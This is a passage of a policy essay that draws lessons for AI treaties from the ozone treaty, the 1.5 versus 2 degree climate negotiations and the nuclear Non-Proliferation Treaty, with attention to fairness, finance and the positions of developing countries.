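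Substitutes mattered even more. Refrigerators work just as well with other gases, so developing countries could have cooling without CFCs. Some replacements were not ready in 1990, and Patten listed the halons used to fight fires on aircraft as one chemical that still lacked one. But companies had good reason to develop replacements once they knew the deadline, and the change cost far less than many had predicted. With frontier AI, the same capability may be both useful and dangerous. For example, the knowledge of viruses that helps a system design a vaccine could also help someone do harm. The condition that a substitute exists therefore holds for a government that would be content with existing models, but not for one that hopes for discoveries only a more capable system could make.

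That also makes the cost of restraint hard to calculate. An engineer can price a foam machine, but lost growth can only be estimated. An incremental-cost rule would work for some parts of an AI agreement, such as safety tests, secure data centers or the extra expense of using an approved model. For lost growth, the two sides would first have to agree on a forecast, and the forecasts of the IMF and the World Bank differ widely.

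Rich countries would probably still gain if they paid. Jones's figure of $100,000 per American to avoid a 1 percent chance of death implies that removing that much risk would be worth about $34 trillion to the United States alone, enough to justify a very generous fund. But in 1990 the American government believed its own estimate of the danger from ozone loss, whereas in 2026 the president called the concerns about AI a hoax.

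Frontier AI has even fewer producers than CFCs did, which helps. But the ozone treaty's trade restrictions worked because the largest economies imposed them on everyone else. If the United States and China both stayed outside an AI treaty, similar restrictions would cut members off from the technology's main suppliers and hurt the members more than the suppliers.

The grace period is the hardest part to copy for AI. CFCs do their damage gradually, so ten more years of modest use in poorer countries delayed the recovery of the ozone layer without preventing it, but a single AI system could cause a catastrophe in its first year. A safer version would copy the 0.3-kilogram ceiling instead, giving each developing country an allowance of computing power well below the level that experts consider dangerous. Most countries would not come near that allowance for years, but China already has, so a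 grace period would let it build the systems the treaty was supposed to stop.

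## The choice between 1.5 and 2 degrees in the climate talks

The climate talks are the closest precedent for a negotiation over AI risk. Governments have spent decades bargaining over how much global warming to accept, knowing that the whole world would share it. Members of the ozone treaty argued about money and deadlines, but once they had decided to end CFC production, they no longer had to settle how much ozone loss was acceptable. In the climate talks, governments wrote two figures into the 2015 Paris Agreement, 1.5 and 2 degrees. Most poorer countries wanted the stricter limit, contrary to the expectation that they would prefer the looser one.

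### A danger without a number

In the UN climate convention of 1992, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate system. They aimed to give ecosystems time to adapt, keep food production safe, and allow economic development to continue. The convention sets no temperature limit, arguably on purpose, as the geographer Petra Tschakert (2015) notes in *1.5°C or 2°C*.

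The figure of 2 degrees Celsius above pre-industrial temperatures came about fairly casually. William Nordhaus used it in the 1970s as a benchmark for his calculations, without recommending it as policy. In 1991 researchers proposed a traffic-light scheme in which 2 degrees roughly separated amber (extensive damage) from red (possible tipping points). European Union ministers adopted 2 degrees as a limit in 1996, mainly to protect coral reefs and other threatened ecosystems.

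Even a temperature limit doesn't specify how likely the world must be to stay below it. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so a limit on warming implies a limit on the total carbon humanity can ever emit. According to the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), a total of about 790 billion tonnes gives the world a better than 66 percent chance of staying below 2 degrees. A government that wanted a 90 percent chance would have to accept a smaller total than one satisfied with 66 percent, yet both could say they supported the same limit. Governments could similarly agree on an AI capability threshold but disagree about how certain everyone must be that no system will cross it.

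### The islands' campaign

In 2008 the Alliance of Small Island States asked scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research what 2 degrees of warming would do to its members. According to Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target*, the scientists found that it would be disastrous for Tuvalu, and the country decided to support a limit below 1.5 degrees. Tuvalu took this demand and a proposal for a legally binding treaty to the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009.

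The proposal split the developing countries. Many African governments supported Tuvalu, while China and India led the opposition. Common Dreams (2009) reported that they feared a new treaty would replace the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets only for developed countries. According to Mother Jones' *The 0.5 Degree Question* (2009), by the last days of the conference 102 countries wanted 1.5 degrees and a smaller, much more powerful group wanted 2. In one account of the final hours, Chinese delegates argued for deleting the 1.5-degree figure, and President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives replied, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?"

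The powerful group won a partial victory when leaders chose 2 degrees in the Copenhagen Accord but promised to consider 1.5 later. After 13 hours of debate, the full conference agreed only to "take note" of the accord, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015). A year later in Cancun, governments formally adopted the 2-degree goal and scheduled a review for 2013 to 2015 to decide whether it was strict enough. The review kept the islands' demand for 1.5 degrees under consideration. A cautious government could similarly accept a looser AI limit than it wanted if the treaty guaranteed a date for reopening the question.

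### What the experts left to politicians

More than 70 experts took part in the review. They expected that at 1.5 degrees up to half of the world's coral reefs might survive, the sea might rise by less than a meter, and farmers would have more scope to adapt. They also warned that there was less evidence on 1.5 degrees than on 2. Meeting the stricter limit would require the same technologies, but sooner and at higher cost, and some of the policies could slow efforts to reduce poverty.

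Governments asked the experts which level was safe. The experts replied that this was a value judgment, and that the existing warming could be unsafe for a village already suffering severe damage. The officials who ran the review concluded that what counts as an intolerable risk may differ between countries. They recommended that governments treat 2 degrees as a "defence line" rather than a "guardrail" up to which everyone would be safe. One of the officials, Andreas Fischlin, told Yeo (2015), in *In-depth*, that 2 degrees was the last line of retreat and that the aim was to stay as far below it as possible.

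Negotiators could apply this distinction to AI. Treating a capability threshold as a guardrail would let a company build right up to it, while treating it as a defence line would require the company to keep a margin. The margin makes more sense when nobody can predict exactly what the next model will be able to do.

Governments bargained over the science itself. In March 2014 they met in Yokohama to approve a summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body. One chart showed how risks rise with temperature, with dotted lines at 2 and 4 degrees. St. Lucia asked for another line at 1.5. Other delegations objected that this would amount to recommending a policy, and also rejected a compromise with a line at every half degree. The chart appeared without any lines. Tschakert, an IPCC author, thought these quarrels looked trivial scientifically but mattered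 politically, because a line would have strengthened one side. The UN's new scientific panel on AI can expect the same kind of dispute if it draws a chart of risk against capability.

*A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) traces the figure to a political push within the negotiations. The IPCC studied it in detail only after governments had adopted it. This suggests that governments need not wait for a scientific consensus before proposing a limit on AI risk, though they will need to defend the number they choose when the evidence arrives.

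### Who opposed 1.5 degrees

Saudi Arabia led the resistance in 2015, with support from China and India. Its delegates raised procedural points, including the legal status of paper and digital documents, but few people believed these were the real reason for its opposition. Oil and gas made up about half of the Saudi economy, and a 1.5-degree limit would leave more of that oil in the ground. Asia Pacific Report's *#COP21* names Russia and Venezuela, two other oil producers, as opponents at the Paris conference.

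China and India worried that a tighter limit would hold back countries whose emissions still had to grow. India's environment minister, Prakash Javadekar, said rich countries had filled the available "carbon space" and "must vacate the space to accommodate developing and emerging economies". He objected to who would bear the cost, so deeper cuts or larger payments by rich countries could in principle have resolved his objection. Saudi Arabia would have lost export income however others shared the burden, and it asked for help diversifying its economy.

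In Paris, India and Saudi Arabia stopped the conference from formally adopting the expert review, so negotiators could not use it as an official basis for decisions. *India and Saudi Arabia reject science for 1.5 degrees goal* (2015) quotes a group of 33 vulnerable developing countries, which responded that they were already losing 2.5 percent of their GDP and 50,000 lives a year.

By then 106 countries supported the 1.5°C limit, and France and Germany had joined the push for it. The UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Paris Agreement* (2015) set the aim of holding warming "well below 2°C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Only six months earlier, Fischlin had warned the islands that they would lose 1.5°C forever if they pressed too hard.

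The island states won the 1.5-degree limit partly because it did not oblige any particular country to act. Each country writes its own pledge, and there is no penalty for pledging too little. Rich countries also secured a sentence stating that the agreement's article on loss and damage, the harm that countries cannot adapt to, provides no basis for liability or compensation. Before the conference, Tschakert had suspected that compensation was part of the appeal of 1.5, since breaking a stricter limit would strengthen the victims' case for payment.

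### Exposure as a reason for caution

Tschakert reports that more than 70 percent of the convention's members favored 1.5 degrees, including nearly all low- and middle-income countries. The main exceptions were the large emerging economies of India, Indonesia, China, Brazil, Argentina and Mexico. Rich countries, apart from some small islands, backed 2 degrees. These positions suggest that poverty did not make countries tolerant of danger, since the poorest would then have preferred 2 degrees.

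Geography explains much of this. Archbishop Desmond Tutu pointed out in 2009 that an average global warming of 2 degrees would mean 3 to 3.5 degrees or more in Africa. Poor countries also have less money for sea walls and irrigation, and more people who live off the land.

*Country-level social cost of carbon* (2018), by Katharine Ricke and colleagues, uses the past relationship between temperature and growth to estimate how much economic harm one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does in each country. The central estimate was $86 for India, the highest in the world, followed by $48 for the United States and $47 for Saudi Arabia. China's was $24. The estimates showed net gains for Russia, Canada and northern Europe, which are cold enough to benefit from some warming. These numbers are very uncertain (the American range was $1 to $118), but India and Saudi Arabia, two of the most exposed economies,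 were also two of the firmest opponents of the stricter limit.

A country's position therefore depended on how much a limit would harm it as well as how much warming would. Rising seas threatened Tuvalu's existence, and it had almost no emissions to cut. India faced serious harm from heat, but hundreds of millions of its people still needed electricity, and coal was the cheapest way to supply it. Saudi Arabia's economy depended on oil, which a limit would restrict. Totals in dollars also hide the most desperate cases, since Tuvalu's economy is so small that its complete destruction would barely change the global figure.

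The islands gave up little by being cautious, just as Kenya gave up little by signing the September Call. African support for 1.5 degrees is better evidence that a country can have large development stakes and still want a strict limit. IPCC experts told the review that Africa would face the highest costs of cutting emissions relative to its income. Most African governments favored 1.5 degrees anyway, though they expected richer countries to do most of the cutting and pay for much of the rest.

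Exposure could have a similar effect on AI negotiations if a catastrophe short of extinction would hit some countries harder than others. Tuvalu took its position after asking scientists what 2 degrees of warming would mean for Tuvalu specifically. A study of what an AI catastrophe would mean for Bangladesh or Nigeria might win more support for a limit than another global estimate of extinction risk.

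### Fair shares of the atmosphere

Countries that agree on a limit still have to decide who gives up what. Two Indian environmentalists, Agarwal and Narain (1991), gave an early and angry answer in *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. The World Resources Institute, an American research group, had published figures that ranked India, China and Brazil among the main sources of greenhouse gases. Agarwal and Narain called this "environmental colonialism". They argued that the oceans and forests that absorb these gases belong to everyone equally, so each country should get a share in proportion to its population. By their count, India and China emitted less than their shares and were not responsible for any of the build-up. Under their proposal, countries that emitted less than their share could sell the remainder to countries that exceeded theirs.

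The institute's president, Gus Speth, agreed that industrial countries were largely responsible and should act first. But he calculated that if China and India raised their emissions per person just to the world average, the global total would grow by 28 percent, and if they reached France's level, by 68 percent. A country that bears little responsibility at first can come to bear much more. China is now the world's largest emitter, and Callahan and Mankin estimated in 2022 that it and India were among the five countries whose emissions had done the most economic damage since 1990.

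Historical responsibility is hard to transfer to AI because there is no stock of past emissions to apportion. A model trained in 2023 does not make the next one more dangerous in the way that past emissions add to later warming, although published weights stay in circulation and research builds on itself. The leading countries have accumulated advantages in chips, data, skills and profits. That is a reason to ask them to pay for safety, but they have not used up anyone else's share of safe AI.

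Equal shares run into a different problem if countries can trade them. Suppose governments allowed 10^27 operations a year for training AI worldwide and divided them among countries by population. India would get about 1.8 × 10^26 and Barbados about 3 × 10^22. If training runs became dangerous at 5 × 10^26 operations, no country could reach that level with its own quota. But if countries could sell their quotas, as Agarwal and Narain proposed for carbon, one company could buy more than half of the world's allowance and use it to train a single dangerous system. Trading carbon quotas leaves the total damage unchanged because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, whereas computing power is more dangerous when it is concentrated.

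Agarwal and Narain also distinguished the "survival emissions" of subsistence farmers from the "luxury emissions" of drivers in rich countries. The philosopher Henry Shue developed this idea in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). He objected to the economists' advice to cut emissions wherever it is cheapest, because that could mean taking a poor family's cooking fuel before a rich family's second car. He argued that emissions people need for a decent life have priority over those they could easily do without.

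For AI, this priority would protect a clinic that uses a model to read X-rays because it has no radiologist, and would rank entertainment lower. But the same model can do both jobs, and most of the catastrophic risk comes from building and releasing a powerful system, so banning frivolous uses would barely reduce it. Shue's priority also covers only what people cannot reasonably get in a less harmful way. If an existing model can read the X-rays, the clinic's needs justify cheap access to that model, but not building a riskier one. That argument is much harder to make if only a new system could find the cure that patients are waiting for.

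Governments of developing countries usually speak of a right to development, as Javadekar did when he asked rich countries to vacate carbon space. Ganti (2023) finds this moral claim strong for several large regions with low past emissions, but in tension with the shared temperature goal because so little of the carbon budget remains. AI risk has no similar budget that rich countries could leave for others to use. If American companies stopped training frontier models, it would not become any safer for an Indian company to train one. A right to development can support a claim to AI's benefits, and perhaps to part ownership of the systems, but it does not make it safe to build another dangerous system.

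The climate convention combines several of these ideas in the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which every state must act, but richer and higher-emitting ones must do more. In *Global environment and international inequality*, Shue argues that three everyday ideas of fairness lead to the same division of costs: those who caused a problem should fix it, those who can afford more should pay more, and nobody should have to pay by giving up the basics of life. In the 1990s, all three assigned the costs of climate change to the same industrial countries, so diplomats could use them interchangeably. Negotiators on AI would have to choose among them, because they assign the costs differently. The United States both creates the risk and can afford to pay. China creates much of the risk but has a far lower income per person. Norway can afford to pay but builds no frontier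 systems.

An AI treaty would also need a way to move countries between categories. The 1992 convention listed the developed countries by name, and Kyoto relied on that list, so China's obligations barely changed as its emissions grew rapidly. In Paris, governments gave up on a fixed division of targets and let every country set its own. Nearly every country joined, but an AI treaty that let countries set their own limits would add little, because AI companies already set theirs.

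### A hundred billion dollars, two years late

The *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) included a side payment. Developed countries set a goal of mobilizing $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing ones, "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". In exchange for the money, recipients would cut emissions and let others check that they had.

The OECD counted $83 billion for 2020 and about $90 billion for 2021, which left a combined shortfall of roughly $27 billion against the target. The total first passed the target in 2022, at $116 billion, and Eco-Business' *How far has the dial really moved in climate finance since COP29?* uses that figure to project later growth.

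Even the $116 billion is in dispute. The expert review had noted that climate finance had no widely accepted definition, and most of the public money took the form of loans. Oxfam counted only the part of each loan that amounted to a subsidy and put the true value for 2022 at no more than $35 billion. Donors could therefore say they had kept their promise while recipients believed they had not. The ozone fund largely avoided this argument because its members had agreed on a list of costs it would cover.

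| Promise | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion a year (Copenhagen, 2009) | 2020 | Met in 2022, by the OECD's count |
| $300 billion a year (Baku, 2024) | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Triple the money for adaptation, to about $120 billion a year (Belém, 2025) | 2035 | No agreement on the figure at the 2026 conference |
| $300 million a year for the Adaptation Fund | Every year since 2022 | $135 million pledged in 2025 |

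Late payment made the next bargain harder. In Baku in 2024, developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year and got a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. The larger sum was kept as a broader aspiration that includes private investment. The chair declared the deal adopted before India could speak. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, then called the amount "a paltry sum" and the document "an optical illusion". An opinion article in the Indian outlet ThePrint links the dispute to the earlier promise, arguing that developing countries have learned to tell "numbers announced" from "money delivered".

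The conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025 added a goal of tripling finance for adaptation, meaning protection against current warming. Vulnerable countries had wanted this by 2030, but the final text moved the date to 2035 and dropped the baseline year for measuring the increase, according to Carbon Brief's *Why COP30's tripling adaptation finance target is less ambitious than it seems*. The Adaptation Fund raised less than half of its yearly target at the conference, as IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* reports. Developing countries hold a majority on the fund's board, but that control does not guarantee that the fund will have much money.

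The fund for loss and damage, which governments agreed to create in 2022, opened a year later with pledges of about $700 million. Carbon Brief calculated that a $20 million claim by Nepal would cover only 0.7 percent of the cost of its floods. Total development aid also fell by 23.3 percent in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026).

A country that gave up frontier AI in return for yearly payments would be taking a bigger risk than the recipients of climate money did. If climate money arrives late, a government can keep burning coal, but a government that had disbanded its research teams and sold its chips could not quickly replace them, and its rivals would meanwhile have moved ahead. Such a country could sensibly ask for most of the benefits in advance, or for the right to resume work if the benefits stopped.

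### Two numbers and 1.5 degrees of warming

Governments were supposed to submit stronger national plans ten years after Paris. By October 2025 only 64 of 197 had done so, and their plans would cut emissions by 10 percent by 2035, about a sixth of what 1.5 degrees requires, according to Carbon Trust's *Did COP30 pass four key tests on emissions, finance, forests and adaptation?* More plans arrived later, and UNDP's *Turning Climate Commitments into Action* lists 113 countries with plans and a projected 12 percent fall in emissions. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

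The World Meteorological Organization found that 2024 was the first year in which the world's average temperature exceeded the 1.5-degree limit, at about 1.55 degrees above pre-industrial levels. The limit applies to the long-term average, so one year does not break it, but that average is now around 1.4 degrees and still rising.

The bargain has nearly failed on the 1.5-degree target but has done better on the 2-degree one. When Tschakert wrote in 2015, the policies in force put the world on course for 3.7 to 4.8 degrees of warming by 2100. In late 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated 2.8 degrees under current policies and 2.3 to 2.5 if countries kept their pledges. Cheap solar panels and batteries account for a good part of the improvement, and nobody can say how much of it is due to the agreement.

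The latest conference, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, ended without an overall political deal. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed pact in the final hours. The pact contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Many developing countries criticized the lack of progress on money. Delegates did settle 36 narrower items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

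Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the Europeans, who they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which is sympathetic to the developing-country blocs, that European officials claimed the support of 130 countries even though groups with more than 100 members were opposed. Only some members of the groups of islands and very poor countries sided with Europe. One developing-country delegate complained that Europe was asking for an end to fossil fuels while buying African gas. A rich country that called for restraint on AI while its companies kept training larger models would face the same complaint.

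Climate negotiators can try again after a failed conference. Temperatures rise by a few hundredths of a degree a year, and everyone can measure the change. If the world overshoots 1.5 degrees, removing carbon dioxide from the air could eventually bring the temperature back down, though it would not restore lost reefs. An AI system that escaped human control might give no such warning, and the harm might be irreversible. Governments could still write two limits into an AI treaty, a strict one as an aspiration and a looser one that everybody can accept, but the looser one would have to be binding from the first day.

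## The nuclear treaty, which offered technology in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, set a limit that bound each member from the start, which the climate talks never achieved. For all but five members, the limit is zero nuclear weapons. In exchange, the members promised to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate disarmament. The technology was an incentive to join, but it had an unusual flaw because a country could use some of it to build the weapons it had renounced.

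### What the members promised

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member agrees in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In Article III it accepts safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all its peaceful nuclear material, which the five nuclear-weapon states are not required to do.

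In return for restraint, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Article VI commits all members, including the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

Under the treaty, most countries made a precise promise in return for two vague ones. Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping Article II, the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It is much harder to say when a nuclear power has broken Article VI, which requires only negotiations on disarmament and sets no deadline. Article IV, which covers sharing peaceful nuclear technology, specifies no sum of money.

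They also had a reason to join that required nothing from the nuclear powers, since their neighbors would make the same promise. A government that wants a bomb only if its rival has one is better off when both renounce the bomb, even if it never receives a reactor.

### Atoms for Peace

The offer of technology predates the treaty. President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" in 1953, and the idea passed into the IAEA's statute and then into the treaty's Article IV (Hymans 2011). The United States and other suppliers trained foreign scientists and exported research reactors. The IAEA, founded in 1957, runs its own technical cooperation program.

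Much of the agency's help now goes to hospitals and farms. The EU (2026) told the agency's board that health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security were the largest areas of spending in 2025. Typical projects set up radiotherapy for cancer patients or breed sterile insects to control pests.

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) forecasts €129.1 million for technical cooperation in 2026, or about €0.7 million for each of the agency's 180 members, though the richer ones mostly give rather than receive. Most of the money comes from a fund with a target of €98 million, to which members contribute voluntarily. Verification funding is more dependable because its €171.4 million comes from the regular budget, which members are obliged to pay. The regular budget also supports development, with €31.1 million to manage technical cooperation and €48.5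 million for nuclear techniques in areas such as health and farming.

G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, complained about this in June 2026. It acknowledged that payments to the fund had reached 99.6 percent in 2025, but the program's total new resources had fallen that year even though more countries were receiving help. The bloc also objected to equipment being delayed or denied and to visa restrictions on its experts. It considers the transfer of nuclear technology the agency's main function and opposes any conditions on aid, including a requirement to improve nuclear security first.

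India's ambassador read one of the bloc's two statements, although India has never joined the NPT. IAEA membership is separate, so a country can refuse the treaty and still receive the agency's help. The ozone fund was a clearer exchange because a country had to join the ozone treaty to get the money. Trade was a stronger inducement to join the NPT than the agency's help. Article III forbids members to export nuclear material to other countries for peaceful use without safeguards, and the main suppliers later required inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. They exempted India from this requirement in 2008.

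### How close a power program comes to a bomb

In 1946 an American government report concluded that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic power needed the "same industry and same technology", according to Miller's 2017 article *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*.

Uranium enrichment shows how much they overlap. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 4 percent, and a bomb needs about 90. Engineers measure the work of enrichment by giving uranium with a share *x* of the isotope a value per kilogram of

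*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

The work of enrichment is the value of the product and waste minus the value of the uranium fed in. Suppose a plant discards uranium at 0.3 percent and recycles the leftovers from later stages. When it has made enough 4 percent fuel to enrich further for a bomb, it has done about 74 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent enrichment. At 20 percent enrichment, it has done 92 percent. The early stages take the most work because the useful isotope is still rare, so the plant has to process a lot of material.

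Reactors offer another route to a bomb, since they produce plutonium as they run. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion, which it described as peaceful.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that civilian nuclear cooperation agreements made countries more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. Even training scientists raised the likelihood, and he concluded that no form of nuclear assistance was proliferation-proof.

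Other researchers have asked which kinds of nuclear help make proliferation more likely. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's own assistance program. In Miller's summary, it found that countries that received help with the fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. Matthew Kroenig, who replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), has linked proliferation to especially sensitive assistance. If they are right, the IAEA could do a lot of good by supporting cancer clinics, with little risk of spreading weapons.

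Miller compared countries with and without nuclear power programs. Those with programs were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, or to succeed if they did seek them. He accepts that a power program makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks it also creates political obstacles. Foreign suppliers, inspectors and intelligence agencies watch the program, so they are more likely to notice a weapons project. The country also has more to lose from sanctions.

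Hymans goes further and argues that civilian cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build weapons. His case study is Yugoslavia, which explored building a bomb but never did.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, while Miller counted countries that were building or running power reactors. Governments already considering a bomb also have a reason to seek civilian nuclear help, which may explain part of the correlation Fuhrmann found.

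But Miller's evidence supports sharing only under close supervision. He calls the fear that reactors would spread weapons a partly "self-defeating prophecy", because it led governments to create the controls that limited the danger. His evidence therefore gives little support for publishing the weights of a powerful AI model (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

### Haves and have-nots

India's best-known objection to the NPT concerns the cut-off date. China tested a bomb in 1964 and so counts as a nuclear power under the treaty. India tested in 1974 and could join only by giving up nuclear weapons. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that year, called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid". India, Pakistan and Israel all stayed out of the treaty.

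Many critics who support the treaty share part of this complaint. Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference*, writes that structural inequalities and the nuclear powers' failure to disarm have long strained the treaty. In 1995, when the original 25-year term ran out, members extended it indefinitely. The countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best leverage, the threat to let the treaty expire.

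Pakistan's warning about "gatekeeping" in AI resembles India's complaint about the NPT. An AI treaty would have a cut-off date like the NPT's if it let companies keep every model trained before a certain day and banned equally capable ones afterward. A ceiling on all future systems, wherever companies build them, would be fairer, though the leaders would keep their head start. Exclusion from AI could do more harm than exclusion from nuclear weapons did. Most countries lost no income by forgoing the bomb, whereas a country shut out of frontier AI might lose growth as well as status and security.

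The treaty's defenders point to its results. It has 191 members. NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa built theirs after 1968, but South Africa dismantled its arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991. North Korea was a member but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Article X allows members to withdraw on three months' notice.

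The NPT is not the only reason for its members' restraint, because many never wanted a bomb and others relied on American protection. Still, even the states without nuclear weapons may be safer under an unequal treaty than they would have been with no treaty. Brazil, for example, has no nuclear weapons, but it also does not face a nuclear-armed Argentina.

### The 2026 review conference

Members review the treaty about every five years. The latest conference, in New York, ended on May 22, 2026, without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022.

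The immediate cause was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on criticizing Iran, while Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, but the sites were also under IAEA safeguards when the United States and Israel bombed them. Governments that agree to inspections of their data centers may worry that a rival could cheat or that an enemy could use the inspections to choose targets.

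Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each of the three failures to a dispute over a single regional issue and thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. This would be encouraging if true, because diplomats could deal with Iran or Ukraine elsewhere. But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that the conference would probably have failed even without the dispute over Iran, because so many other disputes were close to breaking out.

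The draft had already lost much of its content on disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. The five nuclear powers disagreed about whose weapons were the problem, but Flatoff and Kimball report that these states worked together to remove specific commitments. The final draft dropped the first draft's mention of a successor to New START and the principle that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

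A successful conference would therefore have recorded a weaker bargain. This supports *A Broken Bargain* (2026), a BASIC essay arguing that the nuclear powers now treat other countries' restraint as separate from their own. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told these powers it was wrong to assume that other countries would keep their side of the bargain if the nuclear powers did not. But she also noted that the legal obligations remain. The conference did not set off a wave of withdrawals. Countries can distrust the five nuclear powers and still prefer that their neighbors remain without nuclear weapons.

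A developing country that accepted a limit on AI would have good reason to ask for deadlines and measurable duties for the leading countries. It might also want the treaty to expire unless members renewed it, which would preserve the bargaining power that the NPT's members gave up in 1995.

### Which parts of AI could countries share?

Nuclear suppliers can at least choose which parts of the technology to share. The table compares some of their choices with rough equivalents in AI.

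| Nuclear help | How far it helps with a bomb | Rough AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy and crop research | Very little | A finished tool, such as one that reads X-rays |
| A power reactor with imported fuel | Somewhat, because used fuel contains plutonium | Online access to a general-purpose model |
| An enrichment or reprocessing plant | A great deal | Large numbers of advanced chips, or a frontier model's weights |

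Beneficial and harmful uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A hospital cannot turn its radiotherapy machine into a nuclear bomb, but the same general-purpose model can help a doctor with a diagnosis and an attacker with malicious code. As with enriched uranium, the most expensive step serves both purposes, because training a capable model costs far more than adapting it to a harmful task.

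Inspectors can also weigh uranium and plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb. That threshold resembles the known danger point that made cooperation possible in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI, and model weights are files that a recipient can copy without the supplier noticing.

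Online access avoids some of these problems because the developer keeps the weights, can refuse dangerous requests and can close accounts. But the power to close accounts worries countries that fear gatekeepers. The forms of AI that are safest to share are also the easiest to take away, so a treaty built on online access would need rules about when a supplier may cut a country off.

The NPT contains a forgotten attempt at this kind of sharing. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbors with nuclear explosions. Article V promised members without nuclear weapons the benefits of such explosions, under international observation, at a price that excluded the cost of research and development. The nuclear powers would keep control of the devices. The service was never used, but the pricing rule could work for AI. Developers would charge poorer countries only what it costs to run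 a model, while keeping control of the weights.

Prominent writers on AI have been more interested in the nuclear system's controls than in its offer of technology. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems and restrict their use. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared advanced chips to the material for nuclear bombs and proposed keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Neither proposal offers developing countries technology in return for their consent, the way Article IV did.

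Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the nonproliferation approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that governments could hardly enforce it, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that it would concentrate AI in a few companies whose failure could harm everyone. They would rather strengthen society's defenses against misuse. Their objection is strongest for models that people can already download. Few companies have enough chips to build frontier models, so governments could still restrict who builds the most dangerous systems and require the companies they allow to sell access to everyone else.

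## Proposed AI agreements that pay for restraint

Researchers have drafted several AI agreements that would give countries benefits such as chips, access to models, money or a share in a joint laboratory in return for accepting a limit. Governments have adopted none of them. Whether a poorer country should want one depends on what it would give up by accepting the limit.

### The cost of a limit

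A ban on using today's AI would do immediate harm, since doctors, teachers and programmers already rely on it. Most of the draft agreements would leave existing systems running and restrict only the training of stronger ones. A poorer country would then lose whatever benefits those stronger systems would have brought while the restrictions lasted.

The World Bank's and the IMF's estimates of AI's benefits differ too much to show how much a country would give up by accepting restraint. A negotiator would also need to know how much of those benefits depends on systems that don't exist yet.

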